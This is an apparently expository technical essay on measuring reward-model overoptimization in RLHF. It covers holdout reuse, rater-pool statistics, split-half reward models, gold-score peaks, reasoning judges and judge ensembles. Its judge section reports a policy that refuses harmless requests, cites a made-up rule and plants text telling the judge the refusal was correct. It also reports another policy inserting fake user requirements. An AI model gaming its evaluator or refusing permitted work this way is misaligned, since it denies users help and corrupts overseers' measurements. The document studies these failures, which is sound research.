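Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin flip. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then combined 500 of them into one classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set, although no classifier could be expected to score above 50% on new data. A developer would make the same mistake by trying thousands of small style changes, keeping those that seemed to please both rater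 pools, and then measuring the combined result on the same held-out judgments.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an even simpler attack on the leaderboard of a machine learning competition. A contestant submits random guesses, keeps the submissions that score above average, and combines them by taking their majority answer to each question. With $k$ random submissions and $n$ test questions, the false gain grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$, compared with $\sqrt{\ln k / n}$ for picking the best submission. With 200 random submissions and 400 test questions, picking the best one inflates the score by at most 8 points, while taking the majority answer of the better half inflates it by about 15.

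One remedy is to tell the developer less. Suppose a developer consults a fixed set of 400 judgments 20 times and then reports a final win rate from the same set. An exact win rate can take 401 values, so there are $401^{20}$ possible sequences of answers, and each could lead to a different final model. Using the logarithm of that number in place of $\ln k$ in Russo and Zou's bound limits the inflation to 39 points. If the developer hears only "pass" or "fail", there are $2^{20}$ sequences and the limit is 13 points. If testing also stops at the second "fail", only 211 sequences remain and the limit is 8 points. Dwork and colleagues use this kind of counting to justify SparseValidate, a method that gives yes-or-no answers and stops after a set number of failures.

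Their better-known method, Thresholdout, works like this:

1. The analyst asks a question, such as how accurate a classifier is, and a program computes the answer on both the training data and the held-out data.
2. If the two answers are close (within about 0.04 in the experiment), the program returns the training answer. The analyst learns only that the held-out data roughly agree.
3. If they are further apart, the program returns the held-out answer with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
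4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy within about 0.04 of the truth. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes did help predict the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. A developer could copy the method by giving the fresh raters' answers to a separate team, which would tell the training team either that the result was close to that of their own raters or a number with noise added.

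However, the formal guarantee requires too many judgments to be achievable with human ratings. For 20 questions, a tolerance of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one failure, the constants in the proof require about 4.5 million held-out judgments. Dwork and colleagues don't intend those constants for direct use, and their experiment worked with 10,000 held-out examples and looser settings.

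Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Tiny lucky improvements therefore don't change the reported score, so nobody can collect and combine them. The worst-case error grows with $(\ln k / n)^{1/3}$, which for 20 checkpoints and 400 judgments is already 0.2 before any constants, so again the guarantee is weak at the scale of human evaluation. The method can still be useful, as the ranking hardly changed when Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) points out that the Ladder still reveals too much each time it reports a new best score. The paper's variant instead reports an estimate from a random resample of the data.

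The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets for a series of evaluations and demoting each one to a validation set after use. With human raters, the pool that judged this year's finished model could help choose next year's checkpoints, while a new pool judges next year's finished model.

### Retests of heavily used benchmarks

Machine learning researchers have reused the same few test sets for years, and the damage has been surprisingly small given how badly reuse can go in theory.

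In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ranking of the models barely changed, and the newer models, which had had more opportunity to overfit, lost less accuracy than the older ones, which is evidence against overfitting as the explanation for the drop. On ImageNet, AlexNet, an early model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model tested fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The gain between these two models was 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 on the new, a transfer ratio of about 1.07 in the terms used for raters.

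Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They split any drop in accuracy into an adaptivity gap from reusing the test set, a distribution gap from differences between the old and new data, and sampling error. A developer who brings in new raters faces the same ambiguity, since lower marks may only mean that the new raters are stricter. The transfer ratio therefore compares gains instead of marks.

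Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided the ambiguity by studying 120 competitions on the platform Kaggle. Contestants could see their scores on one part of the test data during the competition, while Kaggle kept another part for the final ranking. In most competitions the division was random, so the two parts were equally hard. Some competitions received up to 35,000 submissions, yet the top submissions typically lost less than one point of accuracy to overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls these findings deeply surprising.

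More recent results are consistent with this. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and chose among 30 random settings at a time, using either a validation set or, improperly, the test set. Using the test set inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1 to 1.6 points on a much smaller language dataset, and the best model was the same either way. On CIFAR-10, both methods picked the same settings nearly half the time. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no harm from tuning in about 60% of searches, though tuning did harm flexible models when the validation method was crude.

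Blum and Hardt suggest that overfitting is so mild because most people use a test set only to check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best, which is more or less what the Ladder enforces. Fregonara and colleagues mention another explanation, that models trained for the same benchmark make very similar predictions, so a thousand of them give far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a high score by luck. The same should apply to checkpoints from a single training run.

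Other reasons apply less well to human raters. The test sets were large. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 examples, and few developers will collect that many fresh human judgments for every checkpoint. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* notes that reuse does less harm when each question has many possible answers, but a rater comparing two replies has only two to choose from. The searches were also weak. Fregonara and colleagues drew settings at random, and they warn that a search that learns from earlier scores could overfit more.

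People are safer than test images in one respect. Their slips don't recur on new replies, so a developer can't learn to exploit them as they could an image's fixed label. Each rater's taste does persist, so for a developer who keeps going back to the same pool, the number of people matters more than the number of judgments. For example, one of the competitions with an unusually large gap in the Kaggle study had about 4,000 test examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people.

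### Four hundred judgments from twenty people

The limit of 6 points for the best of 20 checkpoints was calculated for 400 independent comparisons. If 20 raters each make 20 comparisons, the comparisons aren't independent, because a rater who likes the new model's style will tend to vote for it every time.

The usual measure of this is the intraclass correlation, $\rho$, which is the correlation between two judgments by the same person. For $N$ judgments in total and $m$ per person, the number of independent judgments that would be equally informative is

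$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.05$, the 400 comparisons provide only as much information as about 205 independent ones. Even a correlation this small means that raters' personal win rates for the new model typically differ from the average by about 11 points. The table shows how this affects the standard error of a win rate and the limit on inflation (treating the effective number as the number of independent judgments).

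| Raters | Comparisons each | Total | Worth | Standard error | Limit on inflation, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 | 2.5 points | 6.1 points |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 348 | 2.7 points | 6.6 points |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 205 | 3.5 points | 8.5 points |
| 5 | 80 | 400 | 81 | 5.6 points | 13.6 points |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 365 | 2.6 points | 6.4 points |

Getting ten times as many comparisons from the same 20 people helps only slightly more than spreading the original 400 over 100 people. However many comparisons 20 people make, they can't provide more information than $20/0.05 = 400$ independent comparisons.

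Statisticians handle this by treating raters as a random effect, which means regarding them as a sample from a larger population. The variance of the average win rate then has two parts:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{Rm}$$

$R$ is the number of raters, $\sigma_a^2$ the variance between raters' personal win rates, and $\sigma_e^2$ the remaining variance of a single judgment. More comparisons per person shrink only the $\sigma_e^2$ term. If every rater judges the same number of comparisons, an easy way to get a valid error bar is to calculate one win rate per rater and treat those 20 numbers as the data. Treating all 400 votes as separate data points gives an error bar only for what these 20 people prefer.

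If recruiting were free, it would always be best to ask each person only once. In reality, each new rater needs finding, training and perhaps testing. If recruiting one person costs as much as $c$ comparisons, the most efficient number of comparisons per person is

$$m = \sqrt{c \, \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

If recruiting a rater costs as much as 10 comparisons and $\rho = 0.05$, the optimal number of comparisons per rater is about 14. If raters differ more, with $\rho = 0.2$, it drops to about 6.

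Reusing prompts causes the same problem. Suppose all 20 raters judge the same 20 prompts, and two judgments of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1. The 400 comparisons are then equivalent to only about 104 independent ones. Using a new prompt for every comparison would bring the figure back to 205. But if the developer wants to know how two pools differ, both pools should see the same prompts, so that an unusually easy or hard set affects them equally.

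Measuring the difference between pools takes many more people than measuring a win rate. Suppose the training raters prefer the new model 60% of the time, 10 points above an even split, and the true transfer ratio is 0.6, so that fresh raters prefer it 56% of the time. With 20 raters per pool making 20 comparisons each, the 4-point gap has a standard error of 4.9 points, and the check would usually miss it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level, the developer needs the equivalent of about 2,450 independent comparisons per pool, or about 240 raters making 20 comparisons each. Pairing the prompts would reduce this somewhat. Even if each rater could make unlimited comparisons, the developer would need more than 120 raters per pool.

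Taking some of these judgments from training may reduce the policy's reward only slightly. Aouad and colleagues show that the reward a policy can gain from $M$ training comparisons grows at most with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which is extremely slow. They tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a large reward model in place of human raters, and the formula fitted well. By their upper limit, setting aside the raters who supplied a tenth of 300,000 comparisons would lower the attainable gain by less than 1% and leave 30,000 comparisons for checking.

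However, adding raters from the same pool can't remove the error specific to that pool. A thousand people hired by one company and given one set of instructions are still only one pool. If win rates typically vary by 3 points between pools, that uncertainty remains no matter how many people the company hires. Reducing it requires several pools, though each can be small.

### How a fresh pool goes stale

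All of this assumes that held-out raters are independent of the training raters, but the two groups can become alike in many ways even if they share no members.

Written instructions are the most obvious influence the two pools can share. If both pools read that a good answer is detailed and well organized, both may reward padding. Using the same vendor has a similar effect, because it recruits from the same places and may train everyone in the same way. So does using the same screening test. A developer who hires only people who agree with the company's own researchers on a set of sample questions has selected both pools for the researchers' blind spots. Selection of this kind can have a large effect. Recht and colleagues raised accuracies by more than 10 points, almost exactly to the original ImageNet levels, by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images.

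Raters also talk to each other, and in a shared chat room one person's question about how to score a hedged answer can quickly lead everyone to score such answers the same way. Raters in both pools might paste replies into the same chatbot and copy its verdict, in which case the two pools' ratings are not independent. The developer's staff can also carry information between the pools, for example by reading the held-out raters' comments and rewriting the training raters' instructions to match.

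These leaks inflate the transfer ratio. In the earlier example with four parts to a rating, fresh raters saw 60% of the gain. If they shared half of the training pool's specific error, they would see 65%, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the policy was exploiting its raters less. Removing every similarity could bring back the distribution gap, because raters with completely different instructions may disagree with the training raters simply because they are judging something else. A developer could separate the two effects by recruiting one pool that keeps the instructions and changes the people, and another that changes both.

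Finally, repeated use can make a pool of raters less reliable. Raters who have judged ten checkpoints of the same policy may learn to recognize its style, and then vote for or against that style without reading closely. The developer could detect this by comparing their votes with those of new raters on the same replies, which would also give some idea of when to replace a rater.

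## Experiments with split preference data and held-out model judges

Many experiments on the exploitation of feedback use a second model as the held-out judge instead of a second group of people, mainly because a model costs less. In the earlier example, detecting a 4-point gap between two rater pools took about 2,450 independent comparisons per pool for a single policy. A curve with ten checkpoints would need about 25,000 comparisons from fresh raters alone, and researchers usually want several curves. A reward model can score that many replies for little more than the price of computing time.

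A model can also serve as the standard of quality. Gao and colleagues chose a large reward model, which they call the gold model, and defined its score as true quality. They used it to label comparisons, trained a smaller reward model on those labels, and trained the policy against the smaller model. They could then look up the "true" quality of any reply, which is rarely possible when people are the judges.

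Treating the gold model's score as true quality removes part of the problem. Its labels then contain no shared error, pool-specific error or noise, so the only possible failure is that the smaller model copies it badly. The gold model also isn't really a held-out rater, because it labelled the training data. It is more like a perfectly consistent training rater whom the researchers consult again at the end. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. In their set-up, the gold model would take the place of the fooled human, and its approval would count as success.

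### Two reward models from one set of comparisons

For the split-half experiment in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the Anthropic team divided its comparisons into two halves of about 70,000 each. The team trained policies against a reward model fitted to one half and scored them with reward models fitted to the other, so the experiment needed no gold model.

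The team did this with seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one series, every policy trained against the largest reward model, while in the other each trained against a reward model of its own size. Reward models have no common zero point, so the team subtracted each reward model's average score on a separate set of replies before comparing scores.

In every case the two scores rose together at first and later separated, with the held-out score lower. They agreed until about 150,000 training samples. Bai and colleagues think the reward models become unreliable at high scores because they were trained on too few very good replies. Their later measurements fit this explanation. A reward model trained on all their data predicted the workers' choices 74% of the time for replies from the initial model, 70% for replies that an earlier reward model had picked from a batch,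 and 67% for replies from trained policies. As a policy improves, it therefore produces replies that the reward model is worse at telling apart.

Larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly on the largest held-out model, and larger held-out models also distinguished more clearly between better and worse policies. The team capped replies at 32 tokens in this experiment, roughly two dozen words. This left policies little room for padding, which may have made all the reward models look more robust than they were.

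The data was split by comparison, so the two halves had the same raters. A typical conversation contained about four comparisons. If the team shuffled comparisons individually, seven out of eight such conversations would have ended up partly in each half. The split also didn't apply to the reward models' two earlier phases of training, on general text and on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia.

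The paper gives an example of an error shared by several reward models. In response to a question about how US presidential elections work, one writer admits to not knowing, while another gives a fluent, detailed answer that is subtly wrong. The reward models strongly preferred the wrong answer. This may be partly because people wrote both answers, whereas the reward models had been trained on machine-written replies. If a policy learned to bluff in this way, a reward model trained on the other half of the data would probably also score it highly.

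Suppose, in the earlier four-part example, that the reward model averages away the raters' individual noise but adds errors of its own with the same variance, 0.3. A second reward model with completely separate errors would register 70% of the training gain, because both models learn the pool's tastes as well as the errors that everyone makes. If the two models shared half of their own error, the second would register 85%. Fresh raters would see 60%, and true quality would account for only 40%. A split-half test is therefore likely to show a larger gain than fresh raters would.

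The team also asked crowdworkers to compare policies from different stages of a later training run, which is slower but more direct. The workers reported a much smaller improvement than the reward model had predicted. A significant part of this gap came from differences in the conversations being judged rather than from exploitation. During training, the reward model scored single replies to conversations that other models had begun, whereas the workers held whole conversations with the policies. When the team ran the reward model on the workers' conversations, its predictions came closer to the workers' judgments. A developer who calculates a transfer ratio from two different sets of conversations could easily mistake this kind of difference for overoptimization.

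### The same test with simpler reward models

Another way to make reward models trained on separate halves of the preference data agree is to fit fewer parameters, because a model with billions of them can fit a lot of noise. In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) asked a language model to rate each reply on 13 features, such as factuality and readability. They added the reply's length as a 14th feature and fitted only one weight per feature to the human comparisons.

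The researchers trained two reward models with 14 weights each on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons, and did the same with two standard reward models. A small language model then wrote 256 replies to each of 100 prompts. For each pair of reward models, the researchers used the first to pick the best of n replies and the second to score that choice. As n grew, the standard models' scores diverged, while the 14-weight models' scores stayed close. In a further test, about 500 comparisons were enough to make the 14-weight pair consistent.

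In this design, though, two models can agree closely even when both are wrong. Both models in the simpler pair relied on the same language model's ratings, so if it rated a confident falsehood as factual, both would make the same mistake. Two reward models that scored responses only by length would agree perfectly at any n.

Other evidence is needed to show that the simpler models are better, and Go and colleagues provide some. They asked Claude 2, which had played no part in rating the features, to compare the reply each model ranked best of 16 with a random one. The improvement was clear on Anthropic's comparisons, where Claude 2 preferred the simpler model's choice 74% of the time, against 59% for a standard reward model built on the same language model. On SHP, a dataset of human-written answers to questions posted online, the figures were 58% and 56%, with standard errors of about 4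 points, so no improvement was detectable.

Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, repeated the two-model test with features that a language model had discovered. On Anthropic's data, their pairs of reward models agreed about as well as pairs with the hand-written features. On SHP they agreed better, and agreement was highest with only 5 features. The researchers suspect that people's choices in SHP are so noisy that models with more features start to fit the noise.

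Their other results on SHP suggest that this matters in practice. The version with 50 features predicted 67.9% of human choices correctly, against 61.9% for the version with 5. But when each version picked the best of several replies, a judge model preferred the 50-feature version's pick to a random reply only 55% of the time, against 65% for the 5-feature version's pick. On Anthropic's data, the number of features made almost no difference to this win rate. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4 had also rated the features, so the win rates may be somewhat too high for all versions.

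### Where the gold score peaks

Split-half tests show when two reward models begin to disagree, but not when training has gone too far. To detect that, Gao and colleagues used their gold model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it, trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimized against these smaller models with best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

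They measured how far a policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score followed two simple formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

Roughly, $a$ describes how much real improvement comes from optimizing against the reward model at first, and $b$ describes how quickly exploitation reduces it. Each method has its own values of $a$ and $b$. The researchers chose the first formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The second formula can't hold very near the start, because its slope there is infinite.

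The best place to stop is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at

$$d = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a - b\ln d - b$, which gives

$$d = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R = b\,e^{a/b - 1}$$

For example, if $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$ for best-of-n (the numbers are invented), the gold score peaks at $d = 2.5$, where it has risen by 1.25. This is a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 replies. Choosing the best of 60,000 would raise the gold score by only 1.16, so the developer would generate over 40 times as many replies and get a slightly worse one.

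With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$ for reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at 1.48, where $d = e^2 \approx 7.4$ and the KL divergence is about 55. Reinforcement learning also reached a higher gold score than best-of-n in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

The peak is fairly flat, which helps a developer who can't find it exactly. Whatever the values of $a$ and $b$, reinforcement learning loses only 5% of the best possible gain if it stops at half the ideal KL divergence, and 8% if it runs to twice the ideal. For best-of-n, the losses are 9% and 17%. The flatness also means that raters will struggle to say which of several checkpoints near the peak is best, but any of them will be nearly as good as the best one.

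Predicting the peak in advance is much harder. In the reinforcement learning example, lowering $b$ by 10% almost doubles the KL divergence at the peak, from 55 to 106. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a smaller $b$ while $a$ stayed nearly constant, so training against them could go further before the gold score fell. The Anthropic team also found that larger reward models are more robust. Larger policies gained less from training, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

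A KL penalty can act like early stopping, but it doesn't remove the need to find where the gold score peaks. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty raised the training score for a given KL divergence but not the gold score. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

A gold score can also rise for the wrong reasons. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 replies, a small reward model picked the right answer, a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked a reply about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, a typical case of overoptimization. From 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge. This counts as an improvement in the experiment because the gold model is right by definition. Scores for single prompts are noisy, and the curves average over many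 prompts, but averaging wouldn't remove a mistake that the gold model makes consistently.

### How far more comparisons let a developer go

More training data should let a policy train for longer before it starts exploiting the reward model, but how much longer? Gao and colleagues found that reward models with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and that more data improved the gold score, but no clean formula emerged. Aouad and colleagues derived one in September 2026:

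$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold score across replies, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the proportion of all replies that are suitable answers to a given prompt. The proportion $p$ loosely represents how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others.

The formula contains two limits. The first is the earlier limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which applies however good the data are. The second comes from the number of comparisons, $M$, and applies however far the policy moves. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ replies, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a new prompt. The data give no information about any other reply, since the theory treats the qualities of different replies as independent. The best a policy can do is find the top reply among those $2pM$, and the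 expected maximum of $m$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$, where $m$ is about $2pM$ here.

Moving further helps only while $K$ is the smaller of the two terms, so the useful KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If $p$ is 0.01, the limits meet at a divergence of 4.1 (best-of-165) with 3,000 comparisons and 8.7 (best-of-16,000) with 300,000. A hundred times as much data allows about a hundred times as many draws, but it raises the limit on the gain by only 45%.

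The theorem proves only that going further can't raise this limit, not that quality falls beyond that point. In the theory, a policy trained on the best possible estimate of quality would stop improving rather than get worse. Quality falls because real reward models are confidently wrong about unfamiliar replies.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. Then they drew 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score at any value of $n$.

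For the smallest reward model, the square root of $\ln M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for plain $\ln M$ and only 57% for a straight line in $M$. With noisy labels, plain $\ln M$ fitted the smallest model slightly better than the square root did. With noise-free labels, the square root's advantage was clearer for the two larger reward models. The data therefore strongly support slow growth, but support the exact formula a little less strongly.

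The experiment measured the height of the peak, while the rule about how far to train comes from the theory. The experiment used best-of-n and an idealized version of reinforcement learning that reweights existing replies, so it didn't train any policy. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and real policy training as the next things to test.

With human raters, another limit would apply, because $M$ counts comparisons regardless of who supplies them. A hundred times as many comparisons from the same pool would teach the reward model those raters' preferences more precisely, including their mistakes. The policy could then train for longer before the reward model fails, but it would get better at exploiting the raters.

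### Choosing when to stop

Real training has no gold score, so developers have to choose a substitute, and if they choose badly, they can stop training at the wrong time. In the imitation stage of InstructGPT's training, for example, validation loss was lowest after one pass through the data, but OpenAI made 16 passes because the ratings kept improving.

Validation loss can rise even when people prefer the model's answers. This is probably because the loss measures the probability the model assigns to the exact words a labeler wrote, so a model that becomes overconfident about its own wording can have a higher loss and still write better answers. OpenAI chose the final version of the supervised fine-tuning stage by its reward model score on validation prompts, which was reasonable because nothing had yet been trained against the reward model. In the reinforcement learning stage that followed,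 the policy could exploit that score, which made it a poor guide to when to stop.

A growing gap between the training score and a held-out score isn't a reliable signal to stop either. In the best-of-n example, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, suppose the training score rises by 1 for every unit of $d$. (Gao and colleagues saw training scores rise in a roughly straight line.) At $d = 1.5$, the training score has gained 1.5 and the gold score 1.05, a transfer ratio of 70%. The gold score keeps rising until the ratio falls to 50%, so a developer who stopped as soon as the scores diverged would miss real improvement. A better signal to stop is that the held-out score is no longer rising.

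### When the held-out judges share a weakness

A growing number of developers use language models as judges, including reasoning models, which write out an argument before giving a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reasoning makes judges harder to exploit. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which scored replies from 0 to 9. They trained smaller models to reproduce its scores, some with reasoning and some without, and then used them as judges to train three policies.

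With the judges that didn't reason, the results looked like Gao and colleagues' curves. Most policies ended up with the maximum score from their training judge, while the gold judge's score fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

Policies trained against the larger reasoning judges seemed to do far better. Their gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The two scores alone showed no sign of overoptimization.

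The researchers then read about a hundred replies from the most successful policy, which had been trained from Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it consistently refused harmless requests. Its replies cited a made-up rule against the request and included text telling the judge that the refusal was correct. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against this strategy, but the strategy still worked on the gold judge.

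The gold judge was far from independent of the training judges, since it had labelled all their data and the successful reasoning judges had also learned to imitate its written reasoning. When the team trained reasoning judges without that reasoning, the policies no longer got high gold scores. The table compares several of the training judges. Agreement is a standard statistic that equals 100 when a judge's scores on ordinary replies always match the gold judge's.

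| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's marking criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
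| 8B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary replies didn't predict the outcome. The judge with the highest agreement led to low gold scores, and the two 4B judges had almost the same agreement but opposite results. Perhaps the judges that imitated the gold judge's reasoning also learned its weaknesses, so a policy that learned to fool one of them could also fool the gold judge.

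The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had labelled none of the training data, so the gold judge's involvement in training does not fully explain the result. GPT-4.1 is the judge for Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that compares a model's replies with those of a fixed competitor. The prompts were different, and the judge compared two replies instead of scoring one. The policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model released in 2024, still won about 90% of the creative writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. That put it ahead of Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3. On the benchmark's hard prompts, it scored 39%.

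A second policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of replies, reached 91% on creative writing and 86% on hard prompts. It had learned to insert extra requirements into its replies. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own and penalize the competitor for ignoring them.

The trick worked less well for policies that started from two Qwen models. They scored lower on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models. OpenAI also made both GPT-4.1 and the gold judge, so the two may share weaknesses that another company's model lacks. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, a held-out reward model did penalize needless refusals. Whether a held-out model catches a bad behavior seems to depend on the model, and a developer can't easily know in advance which ones will.

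Human raters would probably have caught this exploit. Someone who asks for a short essay and gets a refusal is unlikely to be impressed by a note saying that the refusal was correct, and the training raters would have noticed as readily as held-out ones. Model judges can therefore share errors that people don't make, though people also share errors that a model with access to the right answer wouldn't make. Liu and colleagues suggest training judges on deceptive replies and combining several judges, but averaging the gold judge's scores with GPT-4.1's would hardly have helped, since the refusals fooled both.

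## Experiments with ensembles of raters and reward models

Averaging two judges' scores can greatly reduce the effect of mistakes that only one of them makes, but it doesn't help against a trick that fools both. How much a panel helps therefore depends on how often its members make the same mistakes.

### How many raters a panel is worth

Suppose $J$ raters score the same reply, the error in each score has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of two raters have an average correlation of $\rho$. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are $J$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $J(J-1)$ covariances that average $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $J^2$ gives the variance of the panel's average error:

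$$\text{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{\rho(J-1)}{J}\right)$$

Independent raters would have a variance of $\sigma^2$ divided by their number, so the panel is worth as much as this many independent raters:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

This is the same correction as for repeated judgments by one person, except that $\rho$ now measures how alike different people's errors are. With a correlation of 0.3, ten raters are equivalent to 2.7 independent raters and a hundred are equivalent to 3.26. Adding more raters can't raise this above $1/\rho$, or about 3.3.

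Afrin and Shihab prove that the winner of best-of-$n$ is overrated by at most $\sqrt{2v \ln n}$ on average, where $v$ is the variance of the panel's average error, provided that the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Because this limit depends on the logarithm of $n$, a modest cut in $v$ allows a much larger $n$ with the same limit. For example, if averaging ten raters divides $v$ by 2.7, best-of-1,800 with the panel has the same limit as best-of-16 with one rater.

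In the earlier four-part example, the errors of two raters from the same pool have a correlation of 0.5, because shared and pool-specific error make up half of each rater's error variance. Raters from different pools have only the shared error in common, so their correlation is 0.33. The table shows the results when different panels choose the best of 100 replies and fresh raters from other pools check the choice.

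| Training panel | Counts as | Rise in true quality | Rise in shared error | Rise in other errors | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 60% |
| Ten from one pool | 1.8 | 1.17 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 82% |
| Ten from ten pools | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 94% |

The diverse panel is clearly the best of the three, but shared error rises too. Once the noise has averaged out, the replies that score highest are either good or have a flaw that every rater overlooks. In every row, a third of the gain that fresh raters see is false, so improving the panel raises the transfer ratio but not the share of the transferred gain that is real.

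Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a more optimistic result about averaging $n$ reward models. As $n$ grows, the policy's true quality approaches what a perfect reward model would achieve. The shortfall shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so using four times as many models halves the bound on the shortfall. They assume that the models are independent draws from one distribution and that their expected score for every reply is exactly right, which rules out any shared error. If the models did share an error, the same argument would show their average converging just as fast to the true quality plus that error.

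### Mean, minimum or penalty

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, which is $\lambda$ times the variance of the scores. Suppose five judges score four replies (the numbers are invented, and $\lambda$ is 0.5).

| Reply | True quality | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
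|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad, but one judge loves it | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 2 | 0 | −6 |
| Excellent, but one judge misses the point | 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Bad, but it fools everyone | 0 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Taking the mean protects against small random errors, but one huge error can outweigh four accurate judges, so the bad reply that one judge rates very highly beats the decent one. Taking the minimum prevents this as long as at least one judge scores the bad reply accurately, but it also lets any judge veto an excellent reply. The penalty is a compromise that rejects the reply only one judge rates highly and still puts the excellent reply above the decent one.

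None of the rules protects against the reply that fools every judge. The two cautious rules even rank it first, ahead of the excellent reply, because they favour replies that the judges agree about.

Taking the minimum also requires scores on a common scale. In a panel of ten, a human rater who marks everything two points lower than the others will nearly always set the minimum, so the other nine scores will have little effect. Reward models have the same problem because they lack a common zero point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, addressed this by adding a training term that pulls each model's scores towards zero.

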